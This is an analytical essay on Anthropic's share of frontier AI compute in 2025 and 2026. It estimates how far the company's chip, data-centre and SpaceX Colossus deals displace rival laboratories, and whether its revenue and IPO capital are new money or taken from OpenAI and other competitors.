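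Price can account for the rest. Dividing each company's bill by its average fleet gives about $1.38 per H100e-hour for Anthropic and $2.07 for OpenAI. A discount of a third is large, but about half of Anthropic's fleet was Amazon's cheaper in-house chips. Anthropic's figure is also within the range of $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour for long-term rentals in an August 2025 survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Epoch AI cites.

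If the bills are the better guide, Anthropic would have had only 42% of OpenAI's compute, or about 730,000 H100e, which is 13% of the five-laboratory total. But the two Amazon campuses may have supplied 500,000 to 700,000 of those, leaving few to account for the chips it rented elsewhere. The estimate based on power is more believable, though a share somewhat below 19% would not be surprising.

### Growth during 2026

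These estimates are a year old, and Anthropic has grown quickly since. It spent $5.6 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, and nearly $10 billion in the third, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI calculates that this spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. By early December, it had not published a newer estimate in H100e, so any later share has to be extrapolated.

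At those growth rates, Anthropic's spending would rise from 42% of OpenAI's to 56% in one year. Anthropic's accounts suggest a similar ratio. Its compute costs in the first nine months of 2026 were up by $14.4 billion, or 329%, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* (2026), a Romanian summary of CNBC's reporting. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion for the nine months, and about $29 billion for the year if the fourth quarter only matches the third. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, so the ratio would be 57%.

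Some of the extra money bought less compute per dollar than usual. Anthropic normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but in 2026 demand exceeded those bookings and it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. It also rented a large data centre from SpaceX, possibly at a premium. However, newer chips do more computing per dollar, so Anthropic's compute could have grown faster or slower than its spending.

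Worldwide AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, according to Epoch AI. If world capacity grows 2.6-fold during 2026 and Anthropic's fleet grows fourfold, Anthropic's share will rise from about 7% to 11%. A second method gives a higher estimate. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic. With the same world growth, the two would together have about 28% of the total at the end of the year. If they are level at 5 to 6 GW each, as some forecasters expect, Anthropic would have about 14%.

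Anthropic's share of the five-laboratory total is harder to update because the 2025 figures for DeepMind's and Meta's allocations were already guesses. It has probably risen, unless those two companies moved many more of their chips to frontier work.

### Capacity under contract

Anthropic's commitments are far larger than its spending. As of 30 September 2026, it had signed purchase and lease agreements worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that about $69.8 billion of this falls due within twelve months and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, with the rest due from 2031 to 2045. About $213.8 billion is subject to termination rights or conditions such as financing and permits. The total excludes $125 billion to $150 billion of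 Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031.

None of this measures Anthropic's present share, because the payments cover years of use, much of it on hardware that is not running yet. For example, the $161.2 billion that Anthropic will pay Broadcom to rent TPUs is for five-year leases. Anthropic also announced agreements with Amazon for up to 5 GW of capacity, but the target for 2026 was 1 GW of Trainium chips.

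Converting the money into gigawatts is also risky, because the reported deals imply very different prices per gigawatt. The Information counted $517 billion of deals, which ServerNews put at 14.8 GW, or about $35 billion per gigawatt. But Reuters reported that commitments of more than $417 billion covered 3.5 GW of dedicated capacity, or about $119 billion per gigawatt. The most likely explanation is that the $417 billion also paid for capacity outside those 3.5 GW. $895 billion would buy about 26 GW at the first rate and 7.5 GW at the second.

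Estimating Anthropic's future share also requires a forecast of everyone else's compute. OpenAI's investor memo projected that Anthropic would reach 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027 and OpenAI more than 10 GW, but it predates Anthropic's SpaceX contracts. In the same article, Quartz cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI planned to spend around $600 billion on chips and data centres through the end of the decade. Anthropic's commitments up to 2030 equal about three quarters of that, although this compares signed contracts with a plan, and Anthropic will presumably sign more.

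Comparing Anthropic with the cloud companies is less useful because some of the same computing would be counted on both sides. *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Moody's, the credit rating agency, put the off-balance-sheet commitments of the five largest cloud companies at $2.8 trillion. Some of that money will pay for data centres whose capacity the companies are selling to Anthropic.

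The payments due soonest are a better guide to the next year. If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing fourfold a year from its third-quarter level, it would spend about $100 billion in the twelve months to September 2027, but its commitments for that period are $69.8 billion. Since it books most capacity more than a year ahead, either its spending will grow more slowly or it will have to buy around $30 billion of compute at short notice.

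### How much goes to research and training

Anthropic was closer to OpenAI in compute for research and training than in total compute. In 2025 it spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development, which includes training, and $2.7 billion on inference, a 60/40 split, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of its costs. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly. If a dollar bought the same amount of computing for either use, Anthropic had about 710,000 H100e for research and training at the end of 2025, or 82% of OpenAI's roughly 870,000. Its total compute was 68% of OpenAI's. DeepMind may have had around a million H100e for research and training, but Epoch AI bases that estimate on a line in Google's accounts that also includes spending on staff and philanthropy.

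The scale-up has since gone mainly into research. Anthropic's compute bill rose by $6.6 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use accounted for about $4.7 billion of the increase, or 71%, and serving customers for only $1.4 billion. Anthropic was turning away demand at the time, so it could have sold more of this capacity.

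In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that about 25% of Anthropic's compute served paying customers and the rest went to research and training, according to a Swedish summary, Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026). The 25% figure fits the prospectus, but about 75% is probably too high for research and training. Free access to Claude made up as much as 7% of the compute bill in the first half of the year, and internal use can include work unrelated to building models, such as an accountant using Claude to prepare a budget.

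## Whether Anthropic's compute adds to the total or displaces other users

When Anthropic buys a gigawatt of compute, some of it is capacity that suppliers would not otherwise have built, and the rest would have gone to other users. The displacement rate includes only what rival laboratories lose. How much capacity suppliers can add depends on how quickly they can increase the output of chips, memory and power equipment.

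### What limits the supply of chips

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data. A step called advanced packaging joins the two. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the logic dies and packages the chips, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the memory.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and memory but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. AI companies that wanted more logic dies could outbid the makers of phones and PCs. They had almost no one outside AI to outbid for packaging and memory, so until factories expanded, an extra chip for one AI buyer meant one fewer for another.

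TSMC's packaging capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 35,000 and 40,000 a year later and around 70,000 at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, but the constraint had eased by the end of 2025. Memory then became the bottleneck. By May 2026 all three memory makers had effectively sold out, and the shortage looked likely to last through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, so a big enough buyer can increase the memory supply, though not quickly.

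Some of the memory in American chips was also diverted from other buyers, though by new US export controls rather than by Anthropic. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before the controls closed that market.

Even with spare factory capacity, new compute takes months to arrive. TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and data-centre operators have taken from a few weeks to three months to install it. An order therefore takes at least four to seven months to become running compute. If Anthropic gets capacity sooner than that, it is almost certainly getting chips that somebody had already ordered.

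### The rise in GPU prices

Anthropic needed compute sooner than that in early 2026. It had planned for tenfold growth, but in the first quarter its revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes paying customers running into usage limits and outages.

By May, the hourly price of renting a GPU (the type of chip that Nvidia sells) had risen by about 30% that year. Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause, but does not say how much each contributed. The price of renting an existing GPU normally falls, because new AI chips offer about 30% more computing per dollar each year. The rise therefore suggests that demand had grown faster than supply and that some users were renting less than they would have at the old price.

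The price doesn't show which users were displaced, but universities and small companies probably bore most of the loss because they can least afford a 30% price rise. Higher prices also make new data centres more profitable, which should increase supply later.

### What SpaceX gave up

In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that belongs to SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI. It was to receive more than 220,000 GPUs and over 300 MW within a month. Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at about 300,000 H100e, which is roughly half of what SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025 and 5% of the five-laboratory total. The displacement rate depends on what SpaceX would otherwise have done with the chips, so it may not be 1 even though a rival laboratory owned them and Anthropic now uses them.

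SpaceXAI probably gave up little when SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. It had already moved its own training to the newer Colossus 2, according to The Insider's *Anthropic договорилась о сделке со SpaceX Илона Маска*, which draws on Reuters. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that SpaceX had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other data centres. SpaceX described the deal as a way to earn money from idle capacity, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026).

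Without Anthropic, though, the chips might still have been used. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that in June SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that, given the shortage, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. SpaceX was arguing that its business did not depend on Anthropic, so it had a reason to make replacement sound easy. But it has at least one other tenant, the start-up Reflection AI, which agreed to pay $150 million a month through 2029, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026). If smaller developers like Reflection AI would otherwise have rented Colossus 1, Anthropic's rental moved compute from them to the frontier laboratories.

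Anthropic also rented part of Colossus 2, where the loss to SpaceXAI is easier to see. SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at that site, according to a prospectus passage reproduced in Willison (2026). Under the June terms, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites. After the first three months, either company could leave on 90 days' notice. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said his company had asked for the short term, which suggests he expected to want the chips back.

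Instead, the deal grew. By October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Neither company can give notice before January 2027. At the June price per GPU, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 800,000 GPUs. The real number is probably lower because newer GPUs cost more, but Musk was aiming to have just over a million running at Colossus 2 by the end of the year, so Anthropic is no longer renting only spare capacity. This expansion probably had a higher displacement rate than the original rental, because SpaceXAI could presumably have trained Grok on the same chips.

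Anthropic seems to have paid a high price to get compute quickly. The June terms work out at about $5.30 per GPU-hour. Even if each GPU did the work of two H100s, that would be $2.60 per H100-equivalent hour, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 for long-term rentals in the SemiAnalysis survey of August 2025.

However, SpaceX can use Anthropic's rent to build more compute. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay about $37 billion a year, close to the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre, which is about $38 billion according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026) reports that, after SpaceX's second-quarter results, analysts expected significantly more capital spending from the company. Anthropic may therefore have taken compute from SpaceXAI in 2026 while helping to pay to replace it.

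### The generator orders

In the generator deal, Anthropic took over another company's place in the queue for equipment. OnePWR Solutions, a power supplier in Texas, had ordered the 1.7 GW of gas generators from Caterpillar about two years earlier but needed money to complete the purchase. Stan reports that Anthropic first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR, but took over the orders and the installation work instead.

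The takeover added no generators to Caterpillar's order book. Without Anthropic, OnePWR might have found another backer, or Caterpillar might have sold the machines to a rival laboratory, a cloud company or a business with no connection to AI. Either is plausible, because *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that generators, turbines and transformers can take years to obtain. If nobody else would have found the money, the takeover prevented a delay and so added some power. The deal cannot have affected frontier AI yet, because the generators will only become available over the next two years.

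### Chips and sites built for Anthropic

Anthropic has also promised to rent capacity before anyone builds it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five new data centres with room for 1,428 MW of computing equipment. Before construction began, their developers borrowed about $15.2 billion against future rent from Fluidstack, a cloud company that will supply the space to Anthropic. In a separate deal, lenders committed $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of TPUs for Anthropic to lease, with the money paid out in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives.

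It is hard to know how much of this capacity would have existed anyway. The developers already had sites with large power connections and permits, which are scarce, so another tenant might have taken them. This is even more likely at a new campus in West Virginia, where Anthropic has reportedly agreed to rent 460 MW from Nscale starting at the end of 2027. ITPro's *Reports* (2026) notes that Microsoft had already signed up for 1.35 GW there, so the first phase would probably have gone ahead without Anthropic. But the two contracts come to 1.81 GW, close to the 2 GW the developers first planned to generate, and the campus could grow to 8 GW. Anthropic's order may therefore bring the next phase forward.

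According to Hong, Anthropic secures data-centre space early and commits to chips later, because data centres take longer to arrange but make up a smaller part of the cost. The reserved space does not take chips from other companies until Anthropic fills it, but it can hold a power connection that another company wanted.

Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, provides the clearest sign that chip makers are increasing supply. In the third quarter of 2026, it shipped TPUs with about 2 million H100 equivalents of compute, twice as much as in the second quarter and more than Anthropic's entire fleet at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The number of chips rose by about 65% to roughly 800,000, and the average chip was more powerful. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that TPU shipments for Anthropic were among those increasing, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom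 reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue for the fourth quarter, up from $16.7 billion in the third, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom also plans to work with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 GW of compute for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028.

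But TPUs use the same scarce memory and packaging as Nvidia's GPUs. While memory makers are sold out, more memory for TPUs can mean less for GPUs. The increase in TPU shipments therefore adds to total compute only to the extent that total AI chip output grew faster than it would have without Anthropic.

### Total supply has stayed on trend

There is no clear sign yet that total output is growing faster. Quarterly chip sales are growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, though it is not statistically significant. At 2.5-fold a year, new capacity grows by about 26% a quarter, so a doubling of TPU shipments in one quarter is well above the overall rate. But Epoch AI published the overall trend a week before its new TPU figures, so the trend may not include that jump.

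Capital spending by the largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, also shows no clear sign of a large response to Anthropic's growth. It had been rising by about 70% a year, and in May 2026 Epoch AI found that it was still on this trend and that the companies were planning similar growth for the whole year. Meanwhile, Anthropic's revenue run rate had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in a single quarter. If hyperscalers had responded by building much more, their plans should have moved above the trend.

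This is evidence for displacement, but weaker than it looks. Hyperscalers may have already planned for strong demand from AI laboratories. To keep their spending growing by 70% a year, they also need customers for much more capacity every year, so without Anthropic their spending might have fallen below the trend. Some of the new building for Anthropic, including Fluidstack's sites, is not counted in hyperscaler spending. Epoch AI's observation also dates from only a few months into the surge, when little extra spending would have appeared even if a company had decided to build more.

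Hyperscalers may also be limited in how far they can respond. The combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Beyond that point, they must borrow, sell shares or use up savings to build more. The Fluidstack and TPU deals show that Anthropic's suppliers can still find lenders, but more lending cannot relieve a memory shortage within a few months.

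On balance, the compute Anthropic obtained at short notice in 2026 came mostly from existing supply. Its longer contracts probably add more to the total, but most of that capacity will arrive in 2027 or later.

### Who loses the capacity

Even if the supply of compute is completely fixed, rival frontier labs need not lose much, because they and Anthropic together use less than half of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI, likely users of the rest include advertising systems, cloud customers, smaller developers, companies running open-weight models (which anyone can download), and AI for images, biology and robotics.

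If every other user gave up compute in proportion to what it has, Anthropic's four large rivals would account for between 33% and 46% of the compute given up. The rivals had about 4.9 million H100e, by Epoch AI's median estimates. All users except Anthropic had about 14.8 million if 16 million H100e were running worldwide, or 10.8 million if only 12 million were. With supply fixed, the rivals' share is also the displacement rate. If new supply covered half of Anthropic's purchases, the rate would fall to between 17% and 23%.

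Rivals could lose more than this because they are major buyers of new chips. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold, so OpenAI takes a larger share of new capacity than it holds of the existing stock. Google has to divide its TPUs between customers and its own laboratory, so supplying Anthropic may leave fewer for Google DeepMind. The SpaceX expansion also took capacity from a rival. On the other hand, rivals can outbid most other users when prices rise. A displacement rate between 0.2 and 0.5 seems most plausible for the scale-up so far, but this is a judgement from a handful of cases and could be badly wrong.

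The rate is likely to rise as frontier laboratories take a larger share of the total. Epoch AI illustrates this with two leading laboratories that start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80% within five. Few users outside the frontier would then be left to displace, so an extra gigawatt for Anthropic would have to come mostly from new supply or from other frontier laboratories.

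### Converting compute into days

The displacement rate can be turned into a rough delay. Let $s$ be Anthropic's share of frontier compute and $d$ the displacement rate. If Anthropic disappears, its share $s$ goes with it, but rivals pick up $ds$. The remaining total is $1-s(1-d)$ of what it was. If frontier compute grows fourfold a year, the time it needs to grow back to the original level is

$$\Delta_C=\frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{1}{1-s(1-d)}\right)}{\ln 4}\ \text{years}.$$

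Anthropic's median share of the total is 19.4%. Removing Anthropic's compute would set the total back by 57 days if rivals took over none of it. In the early-2025 freeze, $s$ covers only Anthropic's growth during 2025, which is 16% of the total. The table gives the setback in both cases as of the end of 2025.

| Displacement rate | Anthropic removed entirely | Anthropic frozen at its end-2024 size |
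|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 days | 46 days |
| 0.5 | 27 days | 22 days |
| 0.9 | 5 days | 4 days |
| 1 | 0 days | 0 days |

The freeze would have set total frontier compute back by about three to five weeks if the displacement rate were between 0.2 and 0.5. The estimate depends on how fast frontier compute grows, because faster growth makes up a shortfall sooner. The fourfold growth rate is based mainly on OpenAI, and nobody outside Google and Meta knows how fast their labs' compute has grown. If the total only tripled each year, the 57 days would become 72. Anthropic's share has also probably risen since 2025. At a 25% share and fourfold growth, removing Anthropic's compute entirely would set the total back 76 days with no displacement.

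The same formula gives a rough estimate of the delay from losing one gigawatt. If the five laboratories' compute quadrupled during 2026, they would have about 24.5 million H100e at the end of the year. A gigawatt of Nvidia's GB200 chips is about 1.2 million H100e, or 5% of that. Losing it would delay the total's growth by 13 days at a displacement rate of 0 and by about 6 days at a rate of 0.5.

These are delays in total compute, and the capability of the best model can move in the opposite direction. In the freeze with a displacement rate of 0.5, total frontier compute is 22 days behind if rivals share the freed compute in proportion to what they have. But OpenAI then has 10% more compute than it actually had, which puts it about 25 days ahead of its actual path. If the frontier depended only on OpenAI's compute, and OpenAI learned nothing from Anthropic, Anthropic's growth would have slowed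 the frontier.

The formula also leaves out competitive responses and the chips that rivals can no longer afford when they lose customers to Claude. It treats Anthropic's contribution as a one-time increase in compute, but Anthropic's orders may also change how fast the supply grows. Suppliers may reinvest what Anthropic pays them, and lenders who see it pay on time may finance larger projects. As an illustration, if frontier compute would have grown 3.8-fold a year without Anthropic instead of fourfold, the total without Anthropic would be 28 days behind after two years, and the gap would widen by another two weeks every year. Smaller purchases in 2025 and 2026 could then matter more than the table suggests, but chip sales data are far too noisy to detect a difference of that size in the trend.

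## Whether its revenue and capital are new or taken from rivals

How much compute rivals would have bought without Anthropic depends on their budgets as well as on the supply of chips. Customers and investors who chose Anthropic over a rival left that rival with less to spend, while those who would otherwise have stayed out of AI increased the total that the frontier laboratories could spend.

### Anthropic and OpenAI both grew

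PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose 12-fold to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, which implies about $380 million in 2024. Financial Express gives revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion for the third. Multiplying these by four gives yearly rates of about $46 billion and $68 billion.

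OpenAI's figures come from leaks and company statements. Its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had reached $50 billion by October 2026, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Dagens PS's *OpenAI går back 45 miljarder dollar* reports that OpenAI says its run rate grew by more than 70% in the third quarter. If the run rate was about the same at the end of September as in October, OpenAI added about $21 billion of yearly revenue during the quarter. Anthropic added about $22 billion, measured from one quarter's sales to the next.

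So Anthropic did not grow by shrinking OpenAI, but the totals don't show what OpenAI would have sold without Claude. Epoch AI found in early 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year since passing $1 billion a year, compared with 3.4-fold for OpenAI since it passed the same mark. Without Claude, OpenAI might have grown faster because it had less competition, or more slowly if Claude Code was what persuaded companies to pay for coding agents.

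The comparison also flatters Anthropic a little, because the two companies have booked sales made through cloud companies differently.

### Many customers pay for both

Ramp, a corporate card company, tracks payments by more than 70,000 American businesses. In October 2026, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for AI of any kind, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's economist, Kharazian (2026). Anthropic's share had nearly tripled from 16.6% a year earlier, while OpenAI's was unchanged, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), a commentary on Ramp's data.

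These percentages add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of firms pay for AI at all, so at least 28.6% of firms pay both companies. That is at least 64% of Anthropic's customers on Ramp. Those firms could easily have given OpenAI more of their work if Claude had not been an option. Because Ramp's index counts firms and not dollars, a firm that moved nine tenths of its AI budget to Claude would still count as an OpenAI customer.

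Shares of spending have moved much further. Quartz reports that Anthropic's share of American enterprise AI spending climbed to 40% while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. The numbers appear to come from a survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Even if they are accurate, OpenAI's enterprise sales fell only if the whole market grew by less than 85% over the period, which is very unlikely.

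Ramp has ties to Anthropic too, through the investment firms Coatue and GIC, which own part of Ramp and led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in early 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026). But Coatue is also a possible investor in OpenAI's current round, so these ties don't clearly favour either company. Ramp's sample of card users is a bigger problem. It leans towards technology firms and misses large companies that manage their spending through other providers, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

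### How easily customers could have used another model

The easier it is to replace Claude, the more of its revenue rivals would have earned in its absence. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) describes a VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47% of the companies had replaced the model inside a working application. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering and 36% needed more than a month. The extra work is a nuisance, but a small one compared with going without a model for the two years of the early-2025 freeze.

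Developers who reach models through a gateway switch faster. Data from Vercel, which runs such a gateway, suggest that a model has a half-life of about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models*. Much of this switching may be from one Claude model to the next, since the four most widely used paid models on the gateway were all Anthropic's.

Some of Anthropic's largest customers could have switched to a rival with little trouble. Two unnamed customers supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, and Freedom Bunker thinks they were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Both let programmers choose between models from several companies. Anthropic has since become less dependent on its largest customers. In the first nine months of 2026, its top five made up about 25% of revenue.

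All this shows that rivals could have served Claude's customers with the models they now have, but in the freeze they might not have had those models so soon. Engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Kharazian can assign to a department, and OpenAI narrowed its focus to coding and business customers only after Anthropic had done well with them. For example, if OpenAI would have taken six months longer to match Claude Code without this pressure, Claude's coding sales would be mostly new during those six months and mostly taken from rivals after that.

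Anthropic's revenue more than doubled from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, despite Claude's usage limits and outages. If OpenAI's models had been just as good for the same work, more customers would presumably have left.

### The slowdown in the third quarter

By the summer, customers had better alternatives. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue growth dropped from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Growth rates usually fall as a company gets bigger, but the dollar increase also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. OpenAI grew more than 70% in the same quarter, about twice its earlier trend, and its run rate from business customers doubled.

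Kharazian explained in August, in remarks Сизов quotes, that developers were increasingly choosing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and that Anthropic's Fable 5 had disappointed because of its price and its rules on keeping customers' data. Zvi also mentions the data rules and adds that people disliked several Opus releases. He also credits GPT-6 Astra, but it came out in September and could have affected only the last weeks of the quarter.

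Price cuts explain less of the slowdown. Anthropic told investors that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding that back would raise third-quarter growth only from 47% to 52%. Zvi mentions claims that demand dips in summer, but Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* rejects this explanation for Ramp's customers because they used more tokens (the small pieces of text that AI labs bill by) over the same period.

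Token spending on Ramp barely grew in August and September, although usage rose, and spending on Anthropic's tokens fell by 13% in September. When total spending is flat, a laboratory can gain revenue only by taking it from a rival. The claim that laboratories were only taking share from each other was therefore close to true for those two months in Ramp's sample, which is full of technology firms. It was not true of the market as a whole, since both companies' total revenue grew strongly that quarter.

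If Anthropic had stayed small, rivals would probably have earned at least half of its third-quarter revenue and a smaller share of its spring revenue. No one has surveyed customers about what they would have done, so this is a guess based on how many already pay for both Anthropic and a rival, and how quickly they switch.

### Where the capital came from

Zvi notes that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. The difference, $9.4 billion, is less than half of the roughly $21 billion customers had paid the company since the start of 2024. Customers have therefore paid for more of Anthropic's growth so far than investors have.

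Unspent money can still help a company secure compute, because landlords and chip suppliers are more willing to sign long contracts with a customer that has $130 billion in the bank. But OpenAI would probably have spent the money faster. Dagens PS reports that OpenAI expects to use up about $45 billion of cash in 2026, mostly on computing capacity. If some investors chose Anthropic over OpenAI, their money may be taking longer to buy compute.

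Some of Anthropic's biggest investors are also its suppliers. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion at Anthropic's public offering price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Most of that value comes from the rise in the share price, not from cash they invested. In return, Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Zvi quotes.

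Critics call it circular when a supplier invests in Anthropic and the money comes back to it as sales. A cloud company that invests to sell computing capacity would probably have looked for another AI customer if Anthropic had stayed small. Its investment is therefore less likely than an ordinary shareholder's to be new money for AI.

Google is the hardest case, since it has its own frontier laboratory. In June 2026 it announced plans to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). A company that can raise that much had enough money to fund both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but it may have had to choose between them when dividing up its TPUs.

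Some of Anthropic's revenue also started as investment in its customers. Coatue, for example, invested in both Cursor and Anthropic, and Cursor pays Anthropic for Claude. Venture-backed companies make up much of the 1% of firms that account for 80% of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. These customers might otherwise have spent the same money on OpenAI.

### The public offering and OpenAI's funding round

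Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an initial public offering (IPO) at $83 a share. The offering raised $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion was to go to Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Six technology companies, including Nvidia, Broadcom and Google's parent, Alphabet, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The banks running the offering then used their option to buy more shares, which brought the offering's total to a record $93.5 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. The shares opened at $111.50 and were trading just below $83 five days later. On 2 December the company was worth about $1.45 trillion.

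OpenAI was trying to raise money at the same time. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it had cut this to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and was still struggling to close the round, according to *Finanzierungsprobleme werfen Fragen zum OpenAI-IPO auf* (Stephan, 2026), a German summary of the Financial Times's reporting. An investor in both companies told the newspaper that OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO. About a sixth of what Anthropic raised in its offering and private sale would have covered the $20 billion.

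But OpenAI might have had trouble anyway. Stock markets were falling, and worries about AI spending had also hit Google, Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI's operating loss was about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, compared with Anthropic's $567 million. OpenAI also doesn't seem to need the $20 billion immediately. It closed a $122 billion round in March and expects to use up about $85 billion in 2026 and 2027 combined. Unless much of the March money has yet to arrive, the delay probably hasn't reduced OpenAI's compute so far.

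OpenAI is not listed, so most buyers in the public offering could not have bought its shares instead. They could have bought Alphabet or Nvidia shares from other investors, but that would have given those companies no cash. A larger share of the money from the public offering than of the money from suppliers was therefore probably new to the frontier laboratories' combined budgets.

Anthropic's growth could also have helped its rivals by convincing investors that the whole market was larger. PitchBook (2026) expected the filing to reprice the entire sector, with Anthropic's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service) as the benchmark for OpenAI's offering. OpenAI is asking for a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 47% above its March valuation, which fits a more optimistic view of the market, although investors have yet to accept that price. *The Anthropic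 IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) takes the opposite view and describes OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap" (a down round is a sale of shares at a lower price than before). The listing gave little lift to other technology stocks, and the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% that day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

### From money to compute

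The earlier estimate of the displacement rate, 0.2 to 0.5, took rivals' budgets as given. Suppose instead that a share $b$ of the money behind Anthropic's compute would have reached rival laboratories, through either customers or investors, and that they would have spent it on compute at the same prices. They would then have replaced a share $b$ of Anthropic's purchases directly. Of the remaining $1-b$, they would have picked up the share $d_0$ that the supply of chips implies. The displacement rate becomes

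$$d = b + (1-b)\,d_0.$$

If $b$ is 0.5, the range of 0.2 to 0.5 rises to between 0.6 and 0.75. The freeze would then have set total frontier compute back by 11 to 17 days at the end of 2025, instead of three to five weeks. But 0.5 may be too high for 2025, when Claude's coding tools had fewer close substitutes, so the true delay could lie between the two estimates.

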